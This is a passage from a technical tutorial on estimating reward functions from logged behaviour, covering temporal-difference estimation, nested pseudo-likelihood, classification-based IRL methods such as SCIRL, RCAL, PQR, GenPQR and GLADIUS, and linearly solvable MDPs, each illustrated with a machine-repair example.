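The solution is w₁ = 1.717 and w₂ = −0.438, the same weights that the gradient search reached by repeatedly solving the soft Bellman equation.

A plain logistic regression of the action on the state, which ignores the future, would have returned ln 4 = 1.39 and −ln 3 = −1.10, making the penalty for running a worn machine look two and a half times as large as it is. Much of the operator's reason for repairing a worn machine is to have a good one at the next step, and the plain regression attributes this to the immediate reward.

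The fit is exact with two weights and two states. With thousands of states and a handful of weights, no w reproduces all the log-odds, so the regression fits them only approximately and gives frequently visited states more influence.

### Totals from raw transitions

Counting works for two states, but if the state includes a continuous quantity such as mileage, every row may be different. One solution is to fit a model of the dynamics and calculate the totals from it. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, avoid modeling the dynamics by using temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning technique that compares a prediction made at one step with the prediction made at the next.

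They approximate each feature total by b(s, a)·ω, where b is a list of basis functions, such as powers of the mileage, and ω holds their coefficients. If the approximation is right, the temporal-difference error

φ(s, a) + γ b(s', a')·ω − b(s, a)·ω

averages zero after every state and action. The method requires the error to be uncorrelated, over the rows of the log, with each of the basis functions. This condition is linear in ω, so

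ω = [ Σ b (b − γb')ᵀ ]⁻¹ Σ b φ,

where b' is short for b(s', a'). When γ is zero, the formula is the least-squares regression of the feature on the basis functions. Putting −γ log π̂(a' | s') in place of φ, where π̂ is the estimated policy, gives the entropy correction. No step estimates P(s' | s, a), because the next states in the log stand in for the average over next states. Adusumilli and Eckardt use the action that the agent took next. If the log holds only shuffled triples (s, a, s'), the analyst can replace b(s', a') with its average over the actions of the estimated policy.

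Choosing the ω that minimises the squared temporal-difference error gives the wrong answer when outcomes are random. When the operator runs a good machine, for example, it is sometimes still good afterwards and sometimes worn, and the two states have different totals. The squared error includes this scatter even when the estimate is correct, so minimising the error would pull the two totals towards each other.

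If the basis has one indicator for each state-action pair, the formula gives the same totals as counting. With fewer basis functions, Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the approximation error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the basis allows. This factor is 2 for the machine and 20 when γ = 0.95.

A larger basis can make the estimate worse. In one simulation, Adusumilli and Eckardt generated data on five firms deciding whether to enter each of 1,000 markets, and estimated how much the presence of rivals deters a firm from entering. The true coefficient was 1. The average estimate was 0.90 with a quadratic basis, 0.69 with a cubic and 0.51 with a quartic. With 3,000 markets, the averages rose to 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. The larger bases probably do worse because they fit the noise in the next states, and noise in a regressor tends to shrink its coefficient. Choosing the basis by its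 temporal-difference error on held-out data favoured the quadratic at both sample sizes.

Their second method replaces the basis with any machine-learning method for prediction, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each round predicts the current estimate of the next step's total from the present state and action, multiplies the prediction by γ, and adds the feature. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest a default of 20 rounds. At γ = 0.95, this is guaranteed only to reduce the error to at most 38% of its initial size, so the starting guess matters. They start from the average feature divided by 1 − γ, which already has the right average level.

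### Errors carried over from the first stage

The logit treats the totals as known, although the analyst estimated them from the same log. Small errors in the estimated policy have no first-order effect on the weights, because the operator's policy is the best one for the true weights once entropy is included, so a slightly different policy has almost the same value. Errors in the estimated dynamics do affect the weights. For the machine, overestimating the chance of wear by one percentage point raises w₁ by 0.007.

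With the 2,300-row log, the logit's standard error for w₁ is 0.0776. Accounting for uncertainty in the chance of wear raises it only to 0.0782. The 95% intervals are about 1.56 to 1.87 for w₁ and −0.59 to −0.29 for w₂.

With continuous states the problem is more serious. Flexible estimates of the totals converge more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of agents observed, and they slow down the estimate of w as well. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore add a term to the equation that the logit solves. For each row, the term is

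λ(s, a) × [ w·φ(s, a) − γ log π̂(a' | s') + γ Q̂(s', a') − Q̂(s, a) ].

The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error of the estimated Q-function. The multiplier λ(s, a) measures how much an error in Q̂ at (s, a) would shift the logit equation, including through the totals of earlier states. The multiplier follows a recursion like the one for the totals, but backwards in time.

With this term, first-stage errors cancel to first order, leaving only products of errors. The error in w then shrinks as 1/√n if each first-stage error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The analyst also splits the agents in half and applies the first-stage estimates from one half to the other, so that noise in a row doesn't affect that row's correction.

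Adusumilli and Eckardt tested their estimators on 1,000 simulated datasets. In each, 3,000 firms decided in two periods whether to enter a market, and the model had five continuous state variables and seven weights.

| Estimator | Mean squared error, summed over weights | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear basis | 0.090 | 0.3 |
| Linear basis, corrected | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| Random forest | 0.067 | 45 |
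| Random forest, corrected | 0.097 | 77 |
| Euler equations | 0.068 | 1.0 |
| Counting within 16 groups of states | 1.109 | 0.9 |

The Euler-equation estimator exploits a special feature of this problem, which is that a firm can influence only one state variable, its own last decision. The temporal-difference methods do not need this feature. The traditional approach of grouping the states and counting did more than ten times worse than any of the alternatives.

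The correction made both temporal-difference estimators less accurate. *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) reported a similar result in an earlier simulation of a version of Zurcher's problem with 1,000 buses. For an intercept of 2, the correction reduced the estimate's bias from 0.023 to 0.009 but raised its standard deviation from 0.123 to 0.141. In samples of this size, splitting the data added more noise than the correction removed in bias. The reason to use the correction is that it makes the usual confidence intervals valid in large samples.

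Adusumilli and Eckardt compare their method with full-solution estimators, such as Rust's, only in theory. Full-solution estimators are more precise if the dynamics are known exactly, because they use that knowledge. Usually the analyst has to estimate the dynamics first, and a more flexible model of them adds more error to the estimated weights. With a fully flexible model of continuous states, full-solution estimates no longer converge at the 1/√n rate, while corrected temporal-difference estimates still do. Estimating the dynamics and the weights jointly would be more precise than either approach if the analyst had the right parametric model of the dynamics, but economists seldom do this. Adusumilli and Eckardt conjecture that no estimator can improve on theirs in large samples when the dynamics are unknown.

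### Nested pseudo-likelihood

In small samples, two-step estimates can be badly biased. The entropy correction contains log π̂, which is very sensitive when an action is rare and infinite when the log happens to contain no example of it. Nested pseudo-likelihood, which the economists Aguirregabiria and Mira introduced in 2002, reduces the problem by feeding the fitted model back into the first stage:

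1. Estimate the policy from the log, and compute the totals and corrections.
2. Fit w by logit.
3. Replace the estimated policy with the policy that the fitted model predicts, recompute the totals and corrections, and return to step 2 until w settles.

The machine example shows that the method can work well even from a poor initial estimate. Suppose the analyst starts by assuming that the operator chooses between the two actions with equal probability in both states. The differences in totals are then (0.857, 0.143) and (−0.286, 1.286), and the corrections cancel. The logit is still fitted to the operator's real choices and gives weights of 1.697 and −0.477, already within 0.04 of the correct values. It now predicts a policy of exactly 80% and 25%, so the second round gives weights of 1.717 and −0.438.

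A second round does not help an analyst who starts from the observed frequencies here, because the model has as many weights as log-odds to fit. It helps when there are many states and few weights, because the fitted model then uses the agent's behavior in common states to predict its behavior in rare ones, where raw frequencies are unreliable.

With discrete states, the procedure converges to the full-solution maximum-likelihood estimate, as Adusumilli and Eckardt note for their own recursive version. For a single agent, it improves precision only in small samples. In a very large sample, the first logit is already as precise as the converged estimate, because errors in the estimated policy have no first-order effect.

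This last argument fails when several agents respond to one another, because an error in one agent's estimated policy changes the problem the others face. *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Dearing and Blevins, 2025) develops a version for this case. This version is stable and efficient because it handles all the players' behaviour jointly and updates value functions instead of choice probabilities.

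### Confidence intervals when the reward is not linear

The intervals so far rely on the assumption that the agent's reward is w·φ. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, drops this assumption and allows any reward function that satisfies a normalisation, such as a reward of zero for a repair in every state. The weights are then the coefficients of the linear function closest to this reward, on average over states and actions that the analyst specifies. For example, the cost of replacing an engine remains well defined even if a bus's running costs are not linear in its mileage.

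The estimator starts from a flexible estimate of the reward and adds two corrections. The first compares the actions the agent took with those the estimated policy predicts. The second uses temporal-difference errors, as Adusumilli and Eckardt's correction does. The theory requires the agent to take every action with some minimum probability in every state, and the first-stage estimates to converge fast enough. Under these conditions, the estimator has the smallest variance possible in large samples without further assumptions about the reward or the dynamics, and a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

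The paper's simulations test intervals for the value of a policy, not for the weights. As the sample grew from 2,500 to 10,000 trajectories, the bias in a given policy's value rose from 0.046 to 0.082 without the corrections and fell from 0.036 to 0.014 with them. At the largest sample size, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of 300 runs. Coverage rose from 90% to 94% for a harder target, the value an agent would obtain after adapting to a smaller set of actions.

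Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of acute illness from a 1987 American survey. On each day of an episode, an employed person chose whether to go to work and whether to see a physician. The reward for working without seeing a physician was fixed at zero. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing one, on the first day of illness, was as follows:

| Assumed discount factor | Estimate | 95% interval |
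|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

Each interval covers sampling error for one assumed discount factor. The choices alone don't determine the discount factor, and changing it moves the estimate almost fivefold and affects whether the interval includes zero.

The same analysis estimated that, with a discount factor of 0.90, people's total discounted reward would rise by 0.38 (interval 0.31 to 0.46) if nobody could see a physician in the first three days. This total leaves out the private shocks, and once these are counted, taking away an option can never make an agent of this kind better off.

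### Feature totals as a classifier's scores

SCIRL, introduced by Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, also uses feature totals, but without a model of choice probabilities. It gives each action the score w·μ(s, a) and trains a classifier to find weights under which the expert's action has the highest score in each state. These weights define the reward. Like the two-step logit, SCIRL never has to solve for the best policy.

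The score is the Q-value of taking an action and then following the expert's policy. If the expert's own action has the highest score in every state, no single departure from the expert's policy improves on it, which is enough to make the policy optimal. Classifiers make mistakes and the totals are only estimates, so Klein and colleagues prove the weaker result that the expert's policy is near-optimal for the fitted reward.

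Knowing that the operator's choices are near-optimal does little to narrow down the reward. The operator usually runs a good machine and repairs a worn one. With the totals in the table above, weights of (1, −5) give these two choices the highest scores, but so do weights of (1, 0.3). A classifier that uses only the usual choices therefore can't determine whether the operator likes or dislikes running a worn machine, but the logit can because it also uses the proportions, 80% and 25%.

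A consistent expert also never takes the other actions, so the log has no data on what would follow them. Klein and colleagues fill in the missing totals with a heuristic, and the method succeeded on a car-driving simulator with the expert's trajectories alone. One simple heuristic of this kind would treat an untried action as a wasted step, after which the expert carries on as before, so the totals for that action would be γ times the expert's. All untried actions in a state would then have the same score, so braking for no reason would score the same as driving off the road.

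## Classifying actions, then regressing on the next state

The two-step logit and SCIRL compute feature totals before fitting the agent's choices, so the analyst has to decide what the reward can depend on before using any of the choices. The analyst can instead start with the choices, by training a classifier to predict actions from states. The analyst then treats the classifier's scores as Q-values and converts them into rewards by rearranging the Bellman equation to r = Q − γ E V. Reward features are needed only in the last step, when the analyst regresses the computed rewards on them.

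### Cascaded supervised IRL

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, gave this idea its plainest form. A classifier gives every action in every state a score q(s, a), with the highest score going to the action it expects from the agent. Each row of the log then gets a target

r̂ = q(s, a) − γ q(s', a'),

where a' is the action the classifier expects in the next state. The last step regresses r̂ on features of the state and action. With a linear reward this is the least-squares regression that an analyst would run if the log had a reward column.

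When outcomes are random, rows with the same state and action get different targets. Least squares estimates the average target for each state and action, and the Bellman equation requires the average of q(s', a') over the next states. The scatter is in the dependent variable, so it makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is near-optimal for the estimated reward. They tested the method on a highway driving simulator and on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The method compared well with others when the log held only the expert's transitions, though it needed some heuristics. As with SCIRL, the log contains no data on actions that a consistent expert never takes.

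### A penalty on the implied reward

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, put classification and regression into a single criterion. Their algorithm, RCAL, chooses the scores q that minimise

average of [ max_a { q(s, a) + l(a) } − q(s, a_E) ] + λ × average of | q(s, a) − γ max_{a'} q(s', a') |.

The left-hand average runs over the expert's rows. It is zero when the expert's action a_E outscores every other action by at least 1, because l(a) is 1 for the other actions and 0 for a_E. The right-hand average is the typical size of the reward that the scores imply. It can include rows from any source, even random behaviour, because it concerns only the dynamics. Piot and colleagues reasoned that planning ahead matters most when rewards are sparse (zero nearly everywhere), so they favoured scores that imply small rewards.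 RCAL also needs no hand-made features, because it builds q by boosting, which adds up small decision trees, each fitted to the remaining errors.

Piot and colleagues' main test used five expert trajectories on the highway simulator, with 100 datasets for each trajectory length, and measured how much of the expert's value the learned policy lost. With expert data alone, RCAL did better than the same classifier without the penalty. The methods that output a reward, including SCIRL, did badly because the planning algorithm used to turn their rewards into policies failed to converge on so little data. When 1,000 steps of random driving were added, SCIRL did as well as RCAL, and the classifier without the penalty did much worse than both. RCAL used 30 trees, while SCIRL used 3,645 features. On 100 randomly generated decision problems, RCAL did best with or without the random data, although those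 problems were built to have sparse rewards, which suits the penalty.

All of these tests score behaviour, and none compares the implied reward with the true one. Such a comparison might have exposed a side effect of the penalty, which is that it also penalises randomness in the environment. Suppose that an action leads with equal chances to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4, and that γ = 0.5. If the action's score is 1, its implied reward is zero on average. But in any single row the implied reward is 1 or −1, so the penalty is 1 every time. Piot and colleagues point out that the penalty is never smaller than a penalty on the averaged reward would be, and they regard this as making it stricter, but the extra strictness comes from randomness that has nothing to do with what the agent wants.

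### The offset in the classifier's scores

A more basic problem affects any method that reads a classifier's scores as Q-values. Adding a number φ(s) to every score in state s changes no prediction, so the data cannot fix that number. The target, though, combines scores from two different states, and the offset does not cancel. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020), in *Deep PQR*, show that it changes the reward by

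φ(s) − γ E φ(s'),

which varies with the action as well as the state, because different actions lead to different next states.

In the machine example, two classifiers can both predict the operator's 80% and 25% perfectly. One uses log-probabilities as scores. The other, like most logistic-regression software, sets the score of a repair to zero and gives running its log-odds. Since the operator's choices are random, the target here uses the soft value V(s') = log Σ exp q(s', a') in place of a single next score:

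| State and action | Log-probability score | Implied reward | Log-odds score | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | −0.22 | −0.22 | 1.39 | 0.91 |
| good, repair | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.80 |
| worn, run | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.10 | −1.24 |
| worn, repair | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0 | −0.80 |

Running a worn machine is 1.10 worse than repairing it according to the log-probability scores, and 0.44 worse according to the log-odds scores. If a repair has the same reward in both states, the log-odds scores are right apart from a constant. This is because a repair always leads to a good machine, so its Q-value is the same in both states, which happens to match the software's convention of scoring it zero everywhere. The same convention would give the wrong answer in a problem where the reference action leads to different next states from different starting states.

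The guarantee of Klein and colleagues holds despite the offset, because the same actions are best under every reward in this family. An analyst can therefore ignore the offset if the goal is only to imitate the agent, but not if the goal is to learn what a repair costs. RCAL's penalty selects the offset that makes the implied rewards small, but this choice rests on a guess about the agent rather than on data in the log.

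### PQR and the anchor action

Geng and colleagues settle the offset openly. They assume that one action, the anchor, has a known reward g(s) in every state. Usually the anchor is doing nothing and g is zero. Their method estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward in that order, hence the name PQR:

1. Estimate the policy π from the log.
2. Find the anchor's Q-value. The value of a state is V(s') = Q(s', anchor) − log π(anchor | s'), the formula that Hotz and Miller used with sterilisation, so the Bellman equation for the anchor contains no other action:
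Q(s, anchor) = g(s) + γ E[ Q(s', anchor) − log π(anchor | s') ].
3. Get the other Q-values from the log-odds: Q(s, a) = Q(s, anchor) + log[ π(a | s) / π(anchor | s) ].
4. Regress the value of the next state on s and a, multiply the prediction by γ, and subtract it from Q(s, a).

For the machine, repair is the anchor and its reward is set to zero. The equation for a good machine is then Q = 0.5 × (Q + 1.609), which gives Q = 1.609, and the equation for a worn machine gives the same value. Running a good machine is therefore worth 1.609 + 1.386 = 2.996. The machine's next state is worth 3.219 if good and 1.897 if worn, or 2.558 on average, so the reward for running a good machine is 2.996 − 0.5 × 2.558 = 1.717.

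DeepPQR, the neural-network version, takes its policy from adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy together with a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the agent's. In simulations with 50,000 steps of data and a nonlinear reward, DeepPQR estimated the reward more accurately than AIRL, maximum entropy or an economic estimator restricted to linear rewards. With too little training, its Q-values were poor because each Q-value is the sum of three network outputs, and their errors add up.

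Geng and colleagues also applied it to the decisions of 11 airlines about which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, with staying out as the anchor. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. They then used the reward to predict what would happen if the number of non-stop competitors in each market rose from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. Geng and colleagues concluded that something missing from the data, presumably related to both competition and demand, had distorted the estimated effect of competitors, and fixing the reward's offset does not correct for that.

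### GenPQR

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut found a shorter route to the same rewards. They start from a reward that needs nothing but the classifier, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). Under this reward every state has a value of zero, since log Σ exp log π = log 1 = 0, and softmax choice returns exactly the policy π. It therefore fits the data perfectly, and every other reward that fits has the form

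r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + c(s) − γ E c(s'),

where c(s) is the value of state s under that reward. What remains is to choose c.

A normalisation does this. GenPQR accepts any condition of the form

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s),

where μ is a reference policy and g a known function. An anchor action is the case in which μ always takes that action. Putting the formula for r into the condition gives an equation for c that has the same form as the Bellman equation of someone who follows μ. The procedure is then:

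1. Fit log π with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ_{a'} μ(a' | s') Q(s', a') ].
3. Output r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_{a'} μ(a' | s) Q(s, a') + g(s).

The subtraction in step 3 removes any offset shared by all the actions in a state. This Q-function is a computational device and differs from the agent's own because it sums log-probabilities along the path that μ would follow, whether or not anyone behaves that way.

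For the machine, μ always repairs and g is zero. Repairing a good machine gives Q = −1.609 + 0.5Q, so Q = −3.219. The other entries follow from it:

| State and action | log π | Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | −0.223 | −1.502 | 1.717 |
| good, repair | −1.609 | −3.219 | 0 |
| worn, run | −1.386 | −2.335 | −0.438 |
| worn, repair | −0.288 | −1.897 | 0 |

These are the weights that maximum causal entropy and the two-step logit gave.

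With many states, the analyst solves step 2 by fitted Q-evaluation, which is a loop of regressions. It starts with Q = 0. In each round, every row gets the target

y = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ Σ_{a'} μ(a' | s') Q_old(s', a'),

and a regression of y on s and a gives the new Q. Because Q_old stays fixed during the round, the randomness of the next state again sits in the dependent variable, where it causes no bias.

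After one round, the machine's rewards are 1.39 and −1.10, the same as a plain logistic regression that ignores the future would give. After two rounds they have converged to 1.717 and −0.438, although Q(good, repair) has only reached −2.41 and will eventually fall to −3.219. All the Q-values have the same amount left to fall, so it cancels in the subtraction. Few problems converge this fast. This one does because what happens after a repair doesn't depend on the machine's earlier history.

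Other choices of μ and g suit problems with no natural anchor. The anchor can differ from state to state, or μ can weight all actions equally so that the rewards in each state average zero. In the machine example, equal weighting gives running a reward of 0.70 in the good state and −0.53 in the worn state, while repairing gets −0.70 and 0.53, so the choice of normalisation affects more than the zero point. The analyst can also estimate g from a second dataset, as in one of the experiments below.

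An analyst who only wants to rank policies under the current dynamics and discount factor can stop after fitting the classifier, without normalising the reward. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut prove that, under these conditions, all the rewards that fit give the same difference in value between any two policies. For example, if the machine starts out good, running it when good and repairing it when worn has a value 2.75 higher than constant repair, under both the reward in the table and the unprocessed reward log π.

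### What determines the error

GenPQR comes with a bound on the root-mean-square error of the reward, averaged over the states and actions in the log. After enough rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√(C_μ C) / (1 − γ) × [ ε + √(d_Q / n) + √(d_π / (p n)) ],

where n is the number of transitions.

The terms √(d_Q / n) and √(d_π / (p n)) are the sampling errors of the regression and the classifier. Here d_Q and d_π measure how flexible each model is, which for a linear model is roughly its number of coefficients.

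The approximation error ε is easy to underestimate, because it can be large even when the regression model contains the final Q-function. To keep ε small, the model must also represent, at least approximately, the result of applying one round to any function it contains. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) cites a result showing that repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter model that includes the right answer. In such cases ε is large and the bound guarantees little.

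C_μ and C measure coverage, meaning whether the log contains the data needed for the normalisation. C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s). For an anchor action, it is one over the anchor's lowest probability, which is 1/0.2 = 5 for the machine. C includes the same ratio and also compares the states in the log with the states that μ would visit in the long run. For the machine, C is infinite because an operator who always repaired would end up with only good machines, while a third of the log concerns worn ones. The method still recovers the machine's rewards exactly, so a finite C must be a sufficient condition but not a necessary one.

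Nearly deterministic behaviour affects the bound through both C_μ and p, the lowest probability that the true or the fitted policy gives to any action. If the operator repaired a good machine only once in 1,000 times, a log with 1,500 good machines would probably contain one or two such repairs. There is a 22% chance that it would contain none, which would make the estimated log-probability infinite. Even the difference between one recorded repair and three would change the estimated reward for running a good machine by 1.37. Analysts often clip small probabilities to avoid this, and van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut clipped theirs at 0.01 in their experiments. For this operator, clipping at 0.01 would understate the same reward by 2.9. The methods in this section need an agent that regularly takes actions it considers second-best, and they work worst on the consistent experts for whom Klein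 and colleagues designed the cascade.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects how errors build up over future steps, but it often overstates the error in rewards. Rawat and Rust give the example of adding a constant K to the true value of every state. The Bellman equation is then off by only (1 − γ)K, so with γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in the values produces a Bellman error of 1. A small Bellman error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate values. The reward, however, is calculated as the remainder in the Bellman equation, so it also changes by only 1.

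### Simulated tests

The GenPQR experiments reuse the simulated environment from *Deep PQR*. States have five continuous dimensions, there are five actions, γ is 0.9, and the anchor's reward is zero. Each trajectory has ten steps. Every figure is an average over 100 random seeds, with the true reward available for comparison. In the direct comparison, DeepPQR and GenPQR received the same AIRL policy:

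| Trajectories | Rows with the anchor action | DeepPQR, mean squared error | GenPQR, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The difference is large when anchor rows are scarce and small when they are plentiful. This is expected because DeepPQR learns the anchor's Q-value only from rows where the agent took the anchor action, whereas GenPQR's regressions use every row. GenPQR also took about 30% less time.

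Adding actions has the same effect as removing data. With 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the anchor rows from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The choice of classifier mattered about as much as the choice of method. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.63 with the AIRL policy and 0.37 with a plain neural-network classifier, which also predicted held-out actions better. DeepPQR had an error of 0.79. AIRL's own reward, which can depend only on the state, had a correlation of −0.01 with the true reward, even though its policy was good enough for the other two methods to use. When boosted trees replaced neural networks in the regressions, GenPQR's error rose to 1.07. The trees may not be the cause, because those runs used four rounds, which at γ = 0.9 are guaranteed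 to remove only about a third of the initial error.

The two-source experiment had 20 actions. One dataset recorded states, actions and next states without rewards. The other recorded states and noisy rewards without actions, as a hospital might have outcomes for patients whose treatment nobody wrote down. The rewards in the second dataset give the average reward in each state under the agents' usual behaviour, which can serve as g, with the estimated policy as μ. With 5,000 trajectories of this extra data, the results were:

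| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GenPQR with both datasets | 0.210 |
| GenPQR with the zero-reward anchor | 0.443 |
| DeepPQR | 2.253 |
| GenPQR given the true policy and true g | 0.097 |

Using both datasets beat the anchor in all 100 seeds, but made no clear difference with only 100 extra trajectories. The last row shows that about half of the remaining error came from estimating the policy and g.

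All the experiments used favourable conditions. A softmax planner generated the behaviour, so the behavioural model was correct, and the analyst knew the discount factor. The state and action also determined the next state, except when a trajectory left the allowed region and restarted at random. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well the regressions average over uncertain outcomes.

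### Squared error on sampled next states

The loop of regressions can diverge, and it is natural to ask why one should not fit Q in a single step. The anchor's reward g(s) is known, so for every row in which the agent took the anchor, the analyst could form the error

g(s) + γ V(s') − Q(s, a), with V(s') = log Σ exp Q(s', a'),

and choose the Q-function that makes the sum of squares smallest while still predicting the agent's choices.

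This fails for the same reason as minimising the squared temporal-difference error of the feature totals: the squared error includes the scatter of the next states. Kang and colleagues separate that scatter out:

E[ (g + γV(s') − Q)² ] = ( g + γ E V(s') − Q )² + γ² Var V(s').

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which the analyst wants to minimise. The second is a variance that more data does not remove, but the fit can lower it by giving the possible next states values that are too similar. This cannot happen in fitted Q-evaluation, because the next state's value is fixed by the previous round.

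The machine example has no bias when repair is the anchor, because the outcome of a repair is certain. The result is different if the analyst instead uses running as the anchor, with accounts showing that it earns 1.717 for a good machine and −0.438 for a worn one. At the true Q-function, the next machine after a run in the good state is worth 3.219 or 1.897, and the squared error is 0.109, all of it variance. A fit that minimises the squared error while matching the choice probabilities exactly moves the two values to 3.38 and 2.64. Even with unlimited data, it then reports a reward of 0.66 for repairing a worn machine and 0.08 for repairing a good one, when both should be zero.

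Two independent next states for each row would solve the problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. This is why statisticians call it the double sampling problem. A log has only one next state per row, since nobody can rerun the same moment.

GLADIUS, the algorithm that Kang and colleagues propose, estimates the variance and subtracts it. It trains a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict V(s') from the state and action. The average squared error of this prediction is the variance of V(s'), so the corrected criterion for each row is

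−log π_Q(a | s) + 1[a = anchor] × { ( g(s) + γV(s') − Q(s, a) )² − γ² ( V(s') − ζ(s, a) )² }.

Here π_Q is the softmax policy for Q, and 1[a = anchor] equals 1 in anchor rows and 0 elsewhere. The log-probability determines the differences between Q-values in a state, exactly as an ordinary classifier would, and the term in braces determines the offset. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves ζ as a predictor and a gradient step that lowers the whole criterion by changing Q. At the end, the reward is

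r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ ζ(s, a),

which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* restricts to the states and actions that the log supports. When each action has only one possible outcome, the variance is zero and the analyst can drop ζ from the criterion. For the machine with running as the anchor, the correction removes exactly the 0.109, and the true rewards minimise what is left.

Kang and colleagues report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of Zurcher's problem, including versions with very many state variables. They also prove that its gradient steps reach the best fit even though the criterion is not convex. The proof requires the model of Q to have at least as many adjustable parameters as there are distinct state-action pairs at which the sample evaluates it. A table with one entry per pair meets this condition, as does a very wide neural network.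 A linear Q-function with a few features does not, so the proof does not rule out local minima with a worse fit for that model.

This flexibility can also cancel the correction. If states are continuous, no state-action pair occurs twice, so a sufficiently flexible ζ can reproduce V(s') in every row. The prediction error and the estimated variance are then both zero, and the criterion reverts to the biased one. To estimate the variance, ζ has to average over similar but not identical rows, so the analyst must keep it smooth or stop training early. Like DeepPQR, GLADIUS learns the offset only from rows that contain the anchor action, so it too should be less accurate when the anchor is rare.

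## Estimating rewards when only states are observed

A camera that follows an animal, or a GPS receiver in a car, records where its subject was at each moment but not what the subject decided to do. The log is a list of pairs (s, s'), a state and the state that followed. The methods in the earlier sections all start from the probabilities of the agent's actions, but this log does not record actions. Counting the pairs gives only the probability π(s' | s) that state s' follows state s.

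We can infer little about rewards from these probabilities alone. A leaf on a river moves steadily towards the sea, but its track is not evidence that it values the sea. The analyst has to compare the observed track with how the subject would have moved without steering.

### Paying to change the odds

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, built a decision process around this comparison. It has no list of actions. Each state has a baseline b(s' | s), which Todorov calls the passive dynamics: the probabilities of the next state if the agent does nothing. For a walker on a street map the baseline might be a random walk, and for a moving body it might be drift under momentum and gravity. The agent can replace the baseline with any probabilities π(s' | s), except that it can't reach a state that the baseline never reaches. In return it pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence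 between the two,

KL = Σ_{s'} π(s' | s) log[ π(s' | s) / b(s' | s) ],

which is zero if the agent leaves the baseline alone and grows as it departs from it.

In Todorov's simplest example, an agent receives a penalty of 1 when a coin lands heads and none when it lands tails. If the agent leaves a fair coin alone, the average penalty is 0.5. If it forces the coin to land tails every time, the only penalty is the divergence, which is log 2, or 0.69. The total penalty is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent biases the coin to land heads 27% of the time. In continuous physical systems, where noise and control act in the same directions, the divergence is proportional to the square of the control force, so it can represent effort.

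If q(s) is the reward for being in a state, the value of the state is

V(s) = q(s) + max_π Σ_{s'} π(s' | s) { γV(s') − log[ π(s' | s) / b(s' | s) ] }.

As in the derivation of softmax choice, the best π makes the expression in braces the same for every next state. Its average is then that same number, so V(s) equals q(s) plus the expression in braces. Rearranging gives

log[ π(s' | s) / b(s' | s) ] = q(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

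The left side comes from the log and the baseline, and the right side contains only functions of single states. These processes are called "linearly solvable" because, without discounting, the Bellman equation is linear in exp V. Discounting removes this linearity, but the identity still holds.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, inverted the model to infer q from transitions. They also showed that the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL is the special case with a uniform baseline. The formula that overvalues uncertain moves in ordinary decision processes is correct in a linearly solvable process, because the agent partly controls the outcome.

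### A machine with no recorded actions

This example uses a different machine from the earlier sections. Left alone, it has a 50% chance of being good at the next step and a 50% chance of being worn, whatever its current state. With a caretaker looking after it, a sensor shows that it is good at the next step 80% of the time, again from either state. Nobody recorded what the caretaker did.

The log ratios are ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when the next state is good and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 when it is worn. For a given starting state, q(s) − V(s) is the same in both cases, so subtracting leaves

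γ[V(good) − V(worn)] = ln 4.

With γ = 0.5, the value of a good machine is ln 4 / 0.5 ≈ 2.77 higher than that of a worn one. The log ratio for moving to a good machine is 0.47 from both starting states, so q(s) − V(s) is also the same in both. The rewards therefore also differ by 2.77. Their overall level is arbitrary, because adding C to both rewards adds C/(1 − γ) to both values and changes nothing in the log.

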